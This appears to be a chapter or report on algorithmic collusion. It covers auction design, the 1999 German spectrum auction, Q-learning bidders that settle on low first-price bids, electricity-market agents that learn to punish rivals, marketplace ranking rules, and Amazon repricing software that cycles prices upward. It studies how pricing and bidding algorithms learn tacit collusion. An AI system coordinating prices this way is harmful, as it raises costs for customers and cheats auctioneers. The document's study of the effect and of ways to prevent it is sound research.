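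The age limit resembles the delay k in the two-seller game. If landlords set rents monthly and notice a cut only after 12 months, they need a monthly discount factor of at least 0.96 to sustain high rents. A landlord who values profit a year from now at 90 per cent of profit today has a monthly factor of about 0.99. In this simple game, patient landlords could therefore sustain high rents even with old data, and they can often see advertised rents much sooner. The ban on using private data in current recommendations probably matters more than the age limit.

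Even under a complete ban on shared data, software that learns only from a landlord's own data could still push rents up, as it did in the Greater Boston simulation.

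## Auction formats and the feedback bidders receive

In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid instead. If two bidders offer 8 and 5 for an item, the winner pays 8 under the first-price rule and 5 under the second-price rule. A bidder that values the item at 10 makes no profit by bidding 10 in a first-price auction, so it bids less. In a second-price auction it can safely bid 10, because its bid decides only whether it wins, and the price can't exceed 10.

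When the bidders are buyers, collusion keeps prices low instead of high, and the seller loses. Both of these formats usually use sealed bids, which rivals cannot see. In an ascending auction, bidders see the standing bids and can raise them, so they can also use bids to send each other messages.

### The German spectrum sale of 1999

On 28 October 1999, Germany's telecoms regulator offered ten blocks of mobile-phone spectrum in an ascending auction. Bidding was open on all ten blocks at once and ended when nobody wanted to raise the price of any block. Each new bid had to exceed the standing bid by at least 10 per cent.

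*What Really Matters in Auction Design* (Klemperer, 2002) describes a spectrum auction in which each new bid on a block had to be at least 10 per cent higher than the last. Mannesmann opened with 18.18 million marks per megahertz on blocks 1 to 5 and 20 million on blocks 6 to 10. Raising 18.18 million by 10 per cent gives almost exactly 20 million. T-Mobil, the only other serious contender, could therefore take blocks 1 to 5 at 20 million and leave the rest, giving each company half the spectrum at the same price. T-Mobil did so, and the bidding stopped after two rounds. One of its managers said that there had been no agreement, but that T-Mobil had understood Mannesmann's first bid "as an offer". The minimum raise, which normally keeps an auction moving, also let Mannesmann suggest a price to its rival.

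Grimm, Riedel and Wolfstetter, who had advised one of the bidders, argue in *Low Price Equilibrium in Multi-Unit Auctions* (2001) that the low price did not require even tacit collusion. In their account, Mannesmann's high opening bids first drove out two smaller operators, which already had plenty of spectrum. The two large companies were about equally strong, and each valued every additional block less than the one before.

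Suppose each company values a fifth block at 60 million marks and a sixth at 50 million, and blocks currently cost 40 million. If Mannesmann takes a block from T-Mobil, T-Mobil replaces it by outbidding Mannesmann on another. Each company has five blocks again, but Mannesmann now pays more for one of them. Mannesmann cannot win a sixth block by persisting, because T-Mobil will pay up to 60 million to keep its fifth, and Mannesmann will pay only 50 million for a sixth.

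The auction also had an activity rule. A company that reduced the number of blocks it was bidding for could not increase it later. Such rules stop bidders from holding back until they have seen what everyone else wants. But when T-Mobil bid for only five blocks, the rule kept it from bidding for more later, so Mannesmann no longer had to fear competition for the other five. In a simplified model of the sale, Grimm and colleagues prove that an even split at a low price is the only equilibrium in which every threat is credible. They remark that the activity rule sped up the auction more than the auctioneer wanted.

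Klemperer puts more weight on retaliation, since T-Mobil knew that Mannesmann would bid up blocks 1 to 5 if T-Mobil bid on the others. In both explanations, the low price depended on rules that let each company see and answer the other's bids block by block. The regulator hardly wanted this result, and neither company could gain by changing its bids, so the sale is a good candidate for an unintended equilibrium. But Germany held this sale only once, so the evidence that a different rule would have raised the price comes from theory.

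Bidders can also threaten each other more openly. In a US spectrum auction in 1996 and 1997, US West and McLeod were competing for a licence in Rochester, Minnesota, lot number 378. US West bid $313,378 and $62,378 for two licences in Iowa that McLeod had been about to win. McLeod understood that the last three digits referred to the Rochester lot and stopped bidding for it. It later outbid US West in Iowa, so the punishment cost US West nothing. The digits sent a message to a rival, as did the footnote codes that US airlines attached to their fares. Klemperer discusses ending an ascending auction with one round of sealed bids, to which rivals could not respond.

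### Two Q-learners bid against each other

Advertisers use software to bid in online advertising auctions that last a fraction of a second, and one advertiser may take part in thousands a day. *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (Banchio and Skrzypacz, 2022) tested whether the auction format changes what such software learns, using two Q-learning algorithms, which learn by trial and error.

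Each algorithm values the item at 1 and chooses among 19 bids from 0.05 to 0.95. The winner earns 1 minus the price, the loser earns nothing, and ties are broken at random. The algorithm keeps one estimate for each bid, updates only the estimate for the bid it has just made, and has no record of earlier auctions. If the bidders met only once, competition would push both to bid 0.95 in either format. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions of a million auctions each.

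In second-price auctions, the algorithms ended up bidding 0.95. In first-price auctions, their final bids varied widely from session to session and averaged 0.24, so the auctioneer lost about three-quarters of the competitive revenue.

The theory of repeated games does not predict this gap. Suppose both bidders offer 0.05 until one of them bids more, and then both bid 0.95 forever. With 19 possible bids, the minimum discount factor that sustains the low bids is almost the same in both formats, 0.49 in a first-price auction and 0.51 in a second-price auction. The algorithms had a discount factor of 0.99, far above both thresholds. They also had no memory, so they could not recognise and punish a higher bid.

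One possible explanation is that an algorithm trying bids at random is less likely to find a more profitable bid in a first-price auction than in a second-price auction. When both bidders offer 0.20, each wins half the time and earns 0.5 × (1 − 0.20) = 0.40 on average. A bidder that raises its bid to b in a first-price auction wins every time and earns 1 − b, which is more than 0.40 only if b is below 0.60. In a second-price auction, the same bidder still pays 0.20 and earns 0.80, however high its bid.

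Banchio and Skrzypacz tested this explanation by letting the algorithms try only the bids one step above or below their current one, so that only the step up was profitable in either format. The results barely changed, so the smaller range of profitable bids was not the main cause. The simplicity of second-price auctions, where bidding high is best whatever the rival does, was not the main cause either. They also tested auctions where the winner pays a weighted average of the two bids, which removes that simplicity. The algorithms still bid competitively when the price was close to the losing bid, but did so less often as the winner's own bid gained weight.

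The explanation that survived is that a first-price winner gains by winning narrowly. A typical cycle runs as follows.

1. Both algorithms bid 0.30 and earn 0.35 on average. One of them tries 0.35, wins every auction and earns 0.65, so it switches to the higher bid.
2. The other now earns nothing at 0.30. It tries different bids until it also settles on 0.35.
3. Each wins half the time again but earns only 0.325. The first algorithm still has a high estimate for 0.30 from the earlier period, so it tries to go back. If its rival tries a lower bid at about the same time, both find that 0.30 pays better, and the cycle starts again.

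In a first-price auction against a rival bidding 0.30, 0.35 was the best choice because it was just enough to win. A bidder that goes higher than it needs to has a reason to lower its bid, so the two algorithms tend to return to the same low bid. In a second-price auction, bids of 0.35 and 0.95 earn the same against that rival because the winner pays 0.30 either way. The winner has no reason to lower its bid and the loser has to bid higher to win anything, so both drift to the top of the bidding range. When the researchers added an artificial bias towards low bids, bids in second-price auctions also stayed below the competitive level.

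Banchio and Skrzypacz describe the outcome as tacit collusion, but nothing enforces it. It resembles the correlated learning errors of the pricing algorithms that Banchio and Mantegazza study. Those algorithms also return to an old price because their estimates for it are out of date.

The algorithms seldom settled on bids of 0.05, which would have earned them the most. A bid that low almost never wins while the rival is experimenting, so the algorithm's estimate of its value stays poor. When the researchers added useless negative bids, a bid of 0.05 won more often while the algorithms were experimenting, and more pairs settled there. A reserve price, the lowest bid the auctioneer accepts, can have the same effect. A reserve of 0.20 made the bids below it useless too, which helped the algorithms coordinate on low bids that were still acceptable, and it did not restore competition.

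### Telling bidders what would have won

Up to this point, a losing algorithm learned only that it had lost. Banchio and Skrzypacz then showed both bidders the lowest bid that would have won. An algorithm can use that number to calculate what every possible bid would have earned and update all 19 estimates after each auction.

The feedback breaks the cycle at its third step. Once the rival bids 0.35, the feedback shows that 0.30 would have earned nothing, so the algorithm's estimate for 0.30 keeps falling and it does not return to that bid. In 500 sessions with this feedback, first-price bids rose almost to the competitive level and stayed at about 0.90. A bidder gains nothing by raising a shared bid from 0.90 to 0.95, because this doubles its chance of winning but halves its profit from a win.

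Google made a similar change in 2019, when it moved the display-advertising auctions in Google Ad Manager from second-price to first-price and began telling buyers the "minimum bid price to win" after each auction. Banchio and Skrzypacz see this as support for their result. The change shows that a large auctioneer can put such a rule into practice, but because Google changed the format and the feedback together, we cannot infer what bids would have been without the feedback.

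The feedback also works only if the bidding software uses it to correct its estimates. Banchio and Skrzypacz warn that bidders could switch to algorithms that base their bids on recent ones. The same information could then help bidders take turns winning or punish a rival that bids too much. Germany's fuel-price database poses the same problem.

Bidders also need to be able to trust the feedback. *Do Not Trust The Auctioneer* (Foscari, Tullii and Perchet, 2026) analyses first-price auctions in which a loser sees the higher of the real competing bid and a fake one. The fake bid distorts what the loser learns but never changes who wins.

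The study measures the damage as regret, which is how much less profit a bidder makes while learning than it would have made with the best single bid from the start. Over T auctions, regret grows roughly as √T if the reports are useful and as T^(2/3) if the bidder has to ignore them. For a million auctions, those figures are 1,000 and 10,000, leaving aside constants and slower-growing factors. The bidding method that Foscari and colleagues propose uses the reports when fake bids are low often enough to reveal something, and otherwise relies on the bidder's own wins and losses. To use it, the bidder must know how the fake bids are distributed, which a real auctioneer would have no reason to disclose. The analysis covers only one bidder's regret, so it doesn't show whether an auctioneer would earn more by faking its reports.

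### When different software bids

Bichler, Gupta and Oberlechner (2024), in *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions*, reproduced the low first-price bids. However, the effect was not robust when Q-learners had different settings, and it did not appear when a Q-learner faced other common learning algorithms. They conclude that collusion among bidding algorithms is the exception, and that it would be even rarer in a market less stable than the one they simulated.

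Some advertising exchanges nevertheless reported large losses after they moved to first-price auctions, and some studies found lower bids. Bichler and colleagues offer another explanation. Advertisers often hire specialist firms to bid for them and judge those firms by return on investment, which is profit divided by spending. If an advertisement is worth 10 to the advertiser, cutting a winning first-price bid from 5 to 4 raises profit by a fifth, from 5 to 6, but raises the return by half, from 100 to 150 per cent. A firm that maximises returns therefore has a stronger reason to bid low than one that maximises profit. In a second-price auction, the firm's own bid does not set the price it pays, so this incentive disappears. The researchers find that second-price auctions earn more from these bidders when competition is low, even though each bidder is responding optimally to the others.

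The field evidence is not enough to determine which explanation is right. Exchanges switched at different times, which may have led advertisers to move between them, and advertising budgets changed with the season and the economy. Researchers also cannot see what an advertisement was worth to each bidder, so they cannot tell whether a low bidder was bidding below its value or simply valued the advertisement less.

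*Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (Rawat, 2026) compares several kinds of bidding software in one framework. It uses six factorial experiments, which vary many settings at once in balanced combinations to separate the effect of each setting from the rest. Each experiment has hundreds of runs.

Two of them use Q-learning. In one, every bidder always values the item at 1, and in the other, values change from auction to auction. Another two use contextual bandits, algorithms that learn which bid earns the most given the information about the current item, without considering later auctions. One of these algorithms, LinUCB, favours bids whose results are still uncertain. The other, Thompson sampling, draws a random estimate of what each bid will earn, based on past results, and picks the bid with the highest estimate.

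The last two experiments use budget pacing, which is closer to the software on large advertising platforms. A pacing program spreads a fixed budget over a period, such as a day. In one version, it divides the value of each item by a number μ to get its bid. After each auction it updates that number:

new μ = old μ × e^((payment − B/T)/√T),

where B is the budget and T the number of auctions in the period. Suppose that T is 1,000 and the budget allows a payment of 1 per auction. If the program has just paid 3, μ rises by about 6.5 per cent and its next bid for the same item is about 6 per cent lower. The other version, a proportional-integral controller, adjusts its bids according to how far its total spending is ahead of schedule or behind it.

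| Bidding software | First-price revenue compared with second-price | Effect on revenue of four bidders instead of two |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, constant values | +0.8% | +21% |
| Q-learning, changing values | −11.0% | +24% |
| LinUCB | −19.0% | +57% |
| Thompson sampling | −8.7% | +21% |
| Budget pacing, adjusting μ | +9.0% | +54% |
| Budget pacing, proportional-integral controller | +28.7% | +37% |

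The 0.8 per cent difference could easily be due to chance. The other differences are statistically significant. First-price auctions earned less when contextual bandits were bidding and more when budget-pacing programs were.

Rawat measures inputs and outcomes but does not try to explain the reversal. Budgets probably explain much of it. When budgets are tight, pacing programs adjust their bids until they spend roughly what they have, whatever the auction format. When budgets are loose, the controller's bids reach their upper limit before the money runs out, and first-price auctions, which charge the winner's own bid, then collect more than second-price auctions, which charge the runner-up's. This fits Rawat's finding that, with the controller, first-price auctions had their advantage mainly in markets with loose budgets.

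In the four experiments without budgets, the number of bidders affected revenue more than any algorithm setting did. Among Q-learners with constant values, raising the discount factor from 0 to 0.95 lowered revenue by about 11 per cent, roughly half the effect of removing two of four bidders. Consolidation among bidders may therefore reduce an auctioneer's revenue more than the way their software learns. In the two experiments with budget pacing, budget size mattered most. Quadrupling budgets raised revenue by 94 per cent in one experiment and 72 per cent in the other.

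Rawat's results for Q-learning are hard to reconcile with those of Banchio and Skrzypacz. First-price revenue averaged 0.82 in Rawat's runs, compared with 0.24 in Banchio and Skrzypacz's, partly because half of Rawat's runs had four bidders and half had a reserve price of 0.5. But Rawat's estimated effects imply that even with two bidders, first-price auctions earned about 0.06 more than second-price auctions. Revenue was also 9 per cent higher when Rawat's algorithms updated one estimate at a time than when they updated all of them, whereas updating all of them restored competition in Banchio and Skrzypacz's first-price auctions.

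The two studies differ in several ways that could explain this. Rawat's algorithms experimented heavily for most of each run, and their discount factor was never above 0.95. Low bids seem to depend on a very high discount factor. When Banchio and Skrzypacz added a third bidder, low bids became harder to sustain at a discount factor of 0.99 but returned at 0.999. Their simulations explain convincingly how first-price auctions can go wrong, but the effect seems to occur only under particular settings, so the simulations are weak evidence about real advertising auctions.

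Voters broadly understand electoral formulas, yet those in Canada and India respond to them differently from those in the United States. Bidding programs differ from one another far more than voters do. An auctioneer cannot choose the best format without knowing which software its bidders use, and the bidders can change that software after the auctioneer has chosen. Some auctioneers influence both the format and the software. Google, for example, runs auctions and also offers advertisers its own automated bidding service.

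Rawat points out that budget pacing lowers bids in a way that looks like collusion in the data. An auctioneer that mistook pacing for collusion might follow the Q-learning studies and switch to second-price auctions, which would lower its revenue further. None of the experiments includes LLM agents.

### Power lines and market power

In wholesale electricity auctions, the bidders are often sellers, so collusion raises prices. Each generator states the prices at which it will produce, and the system operator picks the cheapest combination that meets demand without overloading any power line. The same companies bid against each other repeatedly, and Klemperer considers such markets especially vulnerable to collusion. He notes that Britain's regulator suspected collusion in the wholesale market in 1999.

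Generators can also charge high prices without coordinating. When a transmission line is full, cheap electricity from elsewhere cannot reach the customers beyond it, so a generator near them can raise its price. This is market power, and even a generator that maximizes only today's profit will use it.

Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026), in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, tried to tell the two apart. They simulated four generators on a small network, each with a neural network that learned how to bid. They ran 18 markets, covering every combination of three levels of demand, three degrees of difference in the generators' costs, and power lines with or without limits. The algorithms trained for 100,000 rounds in each market.

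Prices were modestly above the competitive level without transmission line limits and much higher with them. The generators could produce 157 megawatts in total, and demand never exceeded 96. Without line limits, any three generators could have met demand, so none was indispensable. Line limits can make a generator indispensable to customers in a particular place.

The researchers then tested three of the most suspicious markets, all with line limits. They first forced one generator to maximise its immediate profit. In the two low-demand markets, its rivals cut into its profit by lowering their offers, then later raised them again. In the medium-demand market, the rivals barely responded and the generator kept its gain.

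In another test, the generators took turns choosing whichever offer immediately earned them the most. In the two low-demand markets, the first moves were profitable, but the resulting competition generally left the generators worse off than before. This did not happen in the medium-demand market. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou conclude that the results in the low-demand markets are consistent with tacit collusion, and that the network explains the high prices in the medium-demand market.

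The remaining test complicates that conclusion. The researchers retrained the algorithms with very little memory and almost no weight on future profits. Punishment disappeared in the low-demand markets, as the theory of repeated games predicts, but the generators' offers did not consistently fall. The researchers still count this as support for collusion, but accept that the network also keeps prices high in those markets. Under the stricter standard of Tran and Yu's audit, punishment would not be needed to explain these high prices. The study therefore gives good evidence that bidding algorithms can learn to punish, but weaker evidence that punishment raised electricity prices.

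The simulated conditions also made learning easier. Demand and costs never changed, and during training the algorithms could use joint market information that rival companies would not normally share, although each algorithm made its offers separately. Because the researchers picked the most suspicious markets, two cases out of 18 are weak evidence of how common such behaviour would be.

If generators keep prices high by punishing one another, the operator could publish less about each round. If prices are high because a power line is full, publishing less would do little to lower them, and the operator would need more transmission capacity or another generator behind the bottleneck.

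## Ranking rules and the prices sellers set

A marketplace's ranking formula allocates customers' attention among sellers, much as an auction allocates an item to a bidder, and sellers compete for that attention partly through their prices. The best position on an Amazon product page is the Featured Offer. According to the CMA's *Notice of intention to accept commitments*, it appears prominently, with one-click buttons for buying from a particular seller, in a display commonly known as the Buy Box. The formula that selects it is more complicated than the background section's rule of always picking the cheapest offer. *Steering in One Click* (Raval, 2022) examined about 800,000 products in four countries and found that the Featured Offer often did not have the lowest price.

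### How prominence enters a seller's profit

A seller's profit on a marketplace is

(price − cost) × customers who see the offer × share of them who buy.

A price increase raises the first term and lowers the third. If the ranking formula takes price into account, the increase lowers the second term too. Suppose that a 1 per cent price increase reduces the share who buy by B per cent and the number who see the offer by V per cent. The most profitable price then satisfies

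(price − cost)/price = 1/(B + V).

For a seller with a cost of 10 and B = 2, the best price is 20 if the ranking ignores price (V = 0). If the formula cuts the seller's views by 3 per cent for every 1 per cent increase in price (V = 3), the best price falls to 12.50, even though the marketplace doesn't set the price.

Some formulas use a cut-off instead. Amazon excludes offers from the Buy Box if it classifies their prices as significantly high or uncompetitive. Germany's Federal Cartel Office objects that this interferes with sellers' freedom to set prices. The Phoenix Center, a think tank, defends the policy with a model in which these exclusions direct purchases towards efficient firms.

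The calculation above treats rivals' prices as fixed. But sellers that respond to one another over many periods can defeat the incentive, as the two matching programs did in the example in the background section.

### Showing only the cheapest sellers

Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2020), in *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms*, analyse a rule they call price-directed prominence. Customers see only the k cheapest of n sellers, whose products are similar but not identical. Demand follows the logit formula from the Q-learning experiment.

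If the sellers compete, the rule drives prices down to cost. A seller outside the cheapest k sells nothing, so it undercuts the others for as long as there is any profit to gain. Customers pay less but have fewer products to choose from. They are better off overall if

k × e^(−c/μ) > n × e^(−p/μ), or k/n > e^(−(p − c)/μ),

where c is the cost, p is the competitive price when customers see every product, and μ measures how much the products differ. In a logit market the competitive markup, p − c, is always larger than μ. The right-hand side is therefore always below e^(−1), or 0.368, and showing more than 36.8 per cent of the products always helps customers. The markup is also always smaller than μn/(n − 1), so showing a share below e^(−n/(n − 1)) always harms them. With ten sellers that limit is 0.329. Showing four or more products helps, and showing three or fewer harms.

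If the sellers fully collude, they charge what a single owner of all the products would charge. This price falls a little when customers see fewer products. When the owner raises the price of one product, some customers switch to another of the owner's products, but more of them leave altogether if fewer products are visible. The price reduction is never large enough to make up for the lost choice. The table applies the formulas to the two-seller market from the Q-learning experiment, where the cost is 1. Consumer surplus is the average benefit, in money, that a potential customer gets from being able to buy.

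| | Price, both products visible | Price, only the cheaper visible | Surplus, both visible | Surplus, only the cheaper visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers compete | 1.47 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Sellers fully collude | 1.92 | 1.80 | 0.33 | 0.29 |

Showing customers only one seller makes collusion somewhat harder to sustain. Suppose n colluding sellers charge the same price and split the total profit equally. A seller that slightly undercuts the others takes the whole profit once, then earns nothing because they respond by pricing at cost. Colluding is better for a seller if its discount factor, the weight it puts on next period's profit relative to this period's, is at least 1 − 1/n. For two sellers this threshold is 0.5, compared with about 0.39 when customers see both products. For ten sellers it is 0.9. Software that reprices every few minutes has a discount factor per period very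 close to 1, so it can meet any of these thresholds. The same rule can therefore help customers in one market and harm them in another, and the marketplace would need to know whether its sellers collude to predict which.

### Rewarding past price cuts

Johnson and colleagues also propose a dynamic version of the rule. In the first period, customers see only the cheapest seller. It remains the only visible seller as long as it does not raise its price and no rival undercuts it by more than a fixed amount. If either condition fails, whichever seller is then cheapest takes its place on the same terms.

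In theory this breaks collusion because it protects a seller from punishment for cutting its price. Suppose two sellers in the market above charge the collusive price of 1.80 and each earn 0.276 per potential customer on average. The cushion is 0.30, and no seller can price below the cost of 1.

1. Seller A cuts its price to 1.79. It takes all the customers and gains the advantage.
2. Seller B tries to punish A, but to win the customers it must price more than 0.30 below A.
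3. A lowers its price to 1.30. B would now have to price below cost, so A is safe.
4. A serves every customer at 1.30 from then on and earns 0.283, which is more than its share of the collusive profit.

Patience does not help the cartel, because A gains in every future period as well as the first. B has the same incentive, and the two sellers cannot both get more than half of the cartel's profit. So with a large enough cushion, the only equilibrium price is cost, even if the sellers are almost infinitely patient.

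The researchers tested both rules on pairs of Q-learning algorithms with a discount factor of 0.95. They varied the share of customers who saw only the seller that the rule selected, while the rest saw both. The table compares each rule with no rule, using results from the 2020 version of the paper. In these results, the simple rule applies to all customers, and the dynamic rule applies to the share at which it worked best, 96 or 99 per cent.

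| | Simple rule: price | Simple rule: surplus | Dynamic rule: price | Dynamic rule: surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products differ more | −7% | −7% | −18% | +25% |
| Products are close substitutes | −8% | +35% | −15% | +75% |

The simple rule harmed customers when products were less similar, as the theory predicts for a cartel. It helped them when products were close substitutes. A full cartel would have cancelled that benefit, but the algorithms were colluding only partially.

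The dynamic rule worked less well than the theory predicts. When it covered every customer, much of the benefit disappeared. A seller without the advantage then sold nothing at a wide range of prices, so its algorithm learned nothing from changing its price. A cushion that was too large caused a similar problem. When the researchers let the algorithms track which seller held the advantage, the best gain in the market whose products differed more rose from 25 to 50 per cent. This suggests that a marketplace should tell sellers how such a rule works so they can design their software for it.

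With three sellers and more differentiated products, the researchers tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration. The dynamic rule raised consumer surplus in 97.8 per cent of them and the simple rule in none. In the version published in *Econometrica*, Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023) say the more sophisticated rules succeed because they stop algorithms from splitting the industry's profit by taking turns serving customers.

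One drawback of the dynamic rule is consolidation. If the rule covers every customer, the seller holding the advantage makes all the sales of the product, so the effective number of sellers is 1. A newcomer with slightly lower costs may be unable to undercut that seller by the full cushion. Johnson and colleagues chose a limited cushion partly for this reason. If the first winner could never lose its position, a market might be stuck with whatever price that seller chose.

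### What a recommender maximises

Many marketplaces rank products by more than price. A recommender system predicts what each customer will do and picks products to serve an objective. In the simulations in *Algorithmic Collusion or Competition* (Xu, Lee and Tan, 2023), this objective determined whether pricing algorithms colluded.

The simulated customers look through a ranked list, and looking further takes effort. The researchers estimated the customers' tastes and search costs from real data. Q-learning algorithms set the prices. In each period, the recommender chooses a set of products for each customer to maximise either the platform's total revenue or the customer's utility, meaning the benefit from the purchase minus its price. A third version picks products at random, as a baseline.

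The recommender that maximised revenue led to higher prices than the baseline, and the one that maximised utility led to lower, non-collusive prices. When the researchers mixed the two objectives, prices changed steadily with the weight on each. The recommender affects prices by changing what the pricing algorithms learn. A seller's algorithm records a poor result for a higher price if the recommender then drops the product, and a good result if the recommender keeps promoting it because each sale brings in more money.

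Showing customers more products sometimes left them worse off, even when the recommender maximised their utility. A longer list makes customers more likely to find something they like. But it also keeps expensive products in view, and because some customers prefer those products and buy them anyway, sellers lose fewer sales when they raise prices. The effect on prices can outweigh the benefit of more choice when products differ a lot, but when products are similar, customers choose mostly on price and a longer list helps them.

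This result conflicts with the simple theory of price-directed prominence. In that theory, competing sellers price at cost as long as at least one of them is hidden from customers, so the best policy is to show all but one. Learning algorithms, however, respond to how much prominence they lose, and a longer list reduces that loss.

Ranking products by each customer's taste may have a similar drawback. A Carnegie Mellon University study suggests that personalised rankings may not benefit consumers when algorithms set prices, even if every customer pays the same price. One plausible reason is that customers who see mostly products they like are less likely to leave when prices rise.

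### What a platform on commission would choose

A platform that earns a percentage of sales has a reason to maximise revenue. Whether it would call the resulting high prices unintended depends on what it knew. A recommender that maximises revenue at today's prices can look harmless to its designers if they assume that sellers will not react, and the collusion that follows could then surprise them. But the collusion is profitable for the platform, so a platform that learns of it has little reason to change the objective. The platform is in a similar position to the large parties in the micro-mega rule, which favour the electoral rules that suit them.

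In Johnson and colleagues' simulations, both of their rules reduced such a platform's revenue per customer, because prices were already below the level that maximises revenue. The platform could gain revenue overall only if lower prices attracted more customers. To offset the loss under the dynamic rule, it needed about 0.3 per cent more customers for each 1 per cent increase in consumer surplus when products were close substitutes, and 2 per cent more when they were less similar. A platform that charges a fixed fee per item has more to gain from the rules, because lower prices can increase the number of items sold. A platform's attitude to collusion can therefore depend on how it charges sellers and how much it wants to grow.

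Platforms can also benefit from consolidation. *Competition for Prominence* (Ciotti and Madio, 2023) models retailers competing to become the one that a platform favours. For a given fee, the model has three equilibria, and in two of them one retailer makes no sales. The platform prefers one of those two, because intense competition for the favoured position holds down the retailers' markups on top of the platform's fee and maximises total demand. Customers may pay less in that equilibrium, although it excludes a retailer.

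Platforms and sellers can also harm customers together without an agreement. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) models a platform that chooses how heavily to weight sellers' payments in its ranking and which products get badges, while sellers write the product descriptions. Neither side observes the other's strategy. If a prominent position makes a manipulative description more effective, the combined harm exceeds the sum of the two separate harms. The paper calls this vertical tacit collusion, but it falls outside the stricter definition in the background section because neither side punishes the other.

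### Repricing software and the Buy Box

Amazon sellers compete for the Featured Offer, and repricing software lets them respond to rivals at once. The immediate effect is lower prices. In *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, Musolff compared prices before and after sellers adopted the software. Adopters cut their prices by about 17 per cent, and market prices fell by about 10 per cent.

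Software companies then developed "resetting" strategies to avoid price wars. A resetting program undercuts rivals for a while, then jumps to a high price to try to get them to raise theirs. The seller briefly gives up the Buy Box so that the undercutting can restart from a higher price.

Hillenbrand and colleagues' small Buy Box market, where two sellers take turns setting a price from 2 to 10, can illustrate how this pays. Seller B always undercuts A by 1. Seller A undercuts B by 1 too, but jumps to 10 once B's price reaches 5. The prices they set are then

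A 10, B 9, A 8, B 7, A 6, B 5,

and the cycle starts again. Over the six periods the sales take place at 5, 9, 8, 7, 6 and 5, an average of 6.67. A earns 2.33 per period and B earns 4.33. If both undercut without resetting until they reached the minimum price of 2, each would earn 1. Seller A does worse than its rival, which wins most of the sales, but it still does better than in a price war.

Musolff shows in a proof that the seller that resets cannot hold one price, because a rival that always undercuts would take every sale. By choosing a high enough top price, the seller that resets can always create a cycle in which it earns something. Hillenbrand and colleagues also found cycles with unequal sellers among the equilibria of their market.

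In the Amazon data, when a seller adopted resetting in a market with fewer than six serious competitors, both competitors' prices and market prices eventually rose by 11.4 per cent. In Musolff's model, where sellers choose a strategy once and delegate pricing to it, the average price over the cycle equals the monopoly price. Cycling was still rare in the data, even in a sample of products where at least one seller used repricing software, but the model implies that it could spread if the available software stays the same.

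Repricing companies advertise that their products "avoid price wars" and "look to raise prices 24/7" once a client has won the Buy Box, according to The Sling, an outlet for antitrust commentary. They have a commercial reason to keep prices high because, as Hillenbrand and colleagues point out, clients with higher profits are more likely to keep subscribing.

The effect of Amazon's rule is harder to determine, because sellers competed for the Featured Offer both when prices fell and when they rose. Software caused the change, so the evidence shows how sellers adapted to the rule but not what prices would have been under another one. The cycles fit a mechanism that depends on prominence, because a small undercut is worth so much only if it wins most of the customers. A related theoretical paper by Friedler and colleagues shows that when inspecting each seller takes buyers the same effort,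 sellers always have a reason to undercut each other and no price is stable. A platform may be able to stabilise the price by giving prominence to one seller selected through a suitable mechanism.

### The UK changes the rule

In a rare case, a UK regulator changed the ranking rule itself. In July 2022 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) began investigating whether Amazon favoured its own retail business and the sellers who pay for its warehouses and deliveries. Amazon agreed to treat all offers equally when it chooses which one to feature, according to the CMA's *Investigation into Amazon's Marketplace*. From 3 May 2024 it could no longer prefer offers because they qualified for Prime, its delivery and membership programme.

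In *Platform Recommendation Algorithms, Niche Market Entry, and Quality Competition*, Cai, Han and Gu (2025) compared the 40 days before the change with the 40 days after it. As a control, they used matched products on Amazon's US site, where the rule stayed the same. The products came from more than 70 popular categories in each country. If prices fell by 1 per cent in the UK and 0.7 per cent in the United States, this method would attribute a fall of 0.3 percentage points to the rule.

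Offers without Prime won the featured position more often, so the rule changed what customers saw. Prices of featured offers fell by about 0.3 per cent compared with those in the United States. Service became slightly worse. The share of featured offers with delivery within five days fell by 1.4 percentage points, and sellers took 2.3 per cent longer to restock. Products received 0.9 per cent more clicks, but their sales ranks worsened by 2.6 per cent, and average ratings fell very slightly.

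Sellers responded differently depending on their rank before the change. Those outside the top 15 cut their prices by about 1 per cent, while those inside it hardly cut theirs but offered fast delivery more often. Sellers with an average rank of 20th or lower also offered nearly 6 per cent more products in each category. Those that usually ranked first or second offered 3 per cent fewer and concentrated on popular products.

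As a result, the number of offers rose by about 11 per cent for products rated 3 stars or less but fell by 0.9 per cent for those rated 4.5 or more. Highly rated products made up most of the sample, so the average number of offers per product fell by 0.5 per cent. MSI's *Does Regulating Platform Recommendation Algorithms Help Sellers and Buyers?* summarises the outcome as more price competition, mainly in lower-rated niche markets, with less variety and fewer purchases overall.

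The finding that purchases fell is the least secure. Cai and colleagues infer it from sales ranks, which compare a product with others in its category. If every product sold 5 per cent less, no rank would change. The worse ranks show that the tracked products, which were the most popular in their categories, sold less relative to others, but not that total sales fell.

The comparison with the United States has limits too. Any other event that affected only the UK in those weeks would look like an effect of the rule. Amazon also promised not to use rival sellers' private data and to let sellers negotiate Prime delivery rates with independent carriers, so the ranking rule was not the only change. Also, 40 days is a short time for sellers to find new suppliers or warehouses.

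Still, this is better evidence about a rule's effects than the Amazon repricing data, because the rule changed on a known date and sellers did not choose it. The CMA wanted sellers to be treated more fairly and did not intend the poorer service or the loss of offers on popular products. Both effects are small, and the study counts offers but does not measure sellers' shares of sales, so it cannot show whether the market consolidated. It also does not test for collusion. The strongest sellers seem to have concentrated on popular products, while weaker ones looked for less crowded markets.

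### When algorithms also bid for advertisements

Sellers can also bid for sponsored positions in Amazon's search results, and some companies sell software that sets prices and advertising bids together. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (Zhao and Berman, 2025) finds that such software can learn to coordinate on prices below the competitive level.

In the basic model, two sellers each choose a price and a bid in every period. The higher bidder usually wins a sponsored position at the top of the page, and both products also appear in the unpaid results below it. The platform takes a percentage of sales as well as the advertising money. Customers with high search costs look only at the top of the page, while patient ones look further down.

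Under ordinary competition, impatient customers make the sponsored position more valuable, so sellers bid more for it and pass the cost on in their prices. Sellers that could coordinate would want to charge more, but they would also want to bid nothing and divide the customers evenly, which would push prices down.

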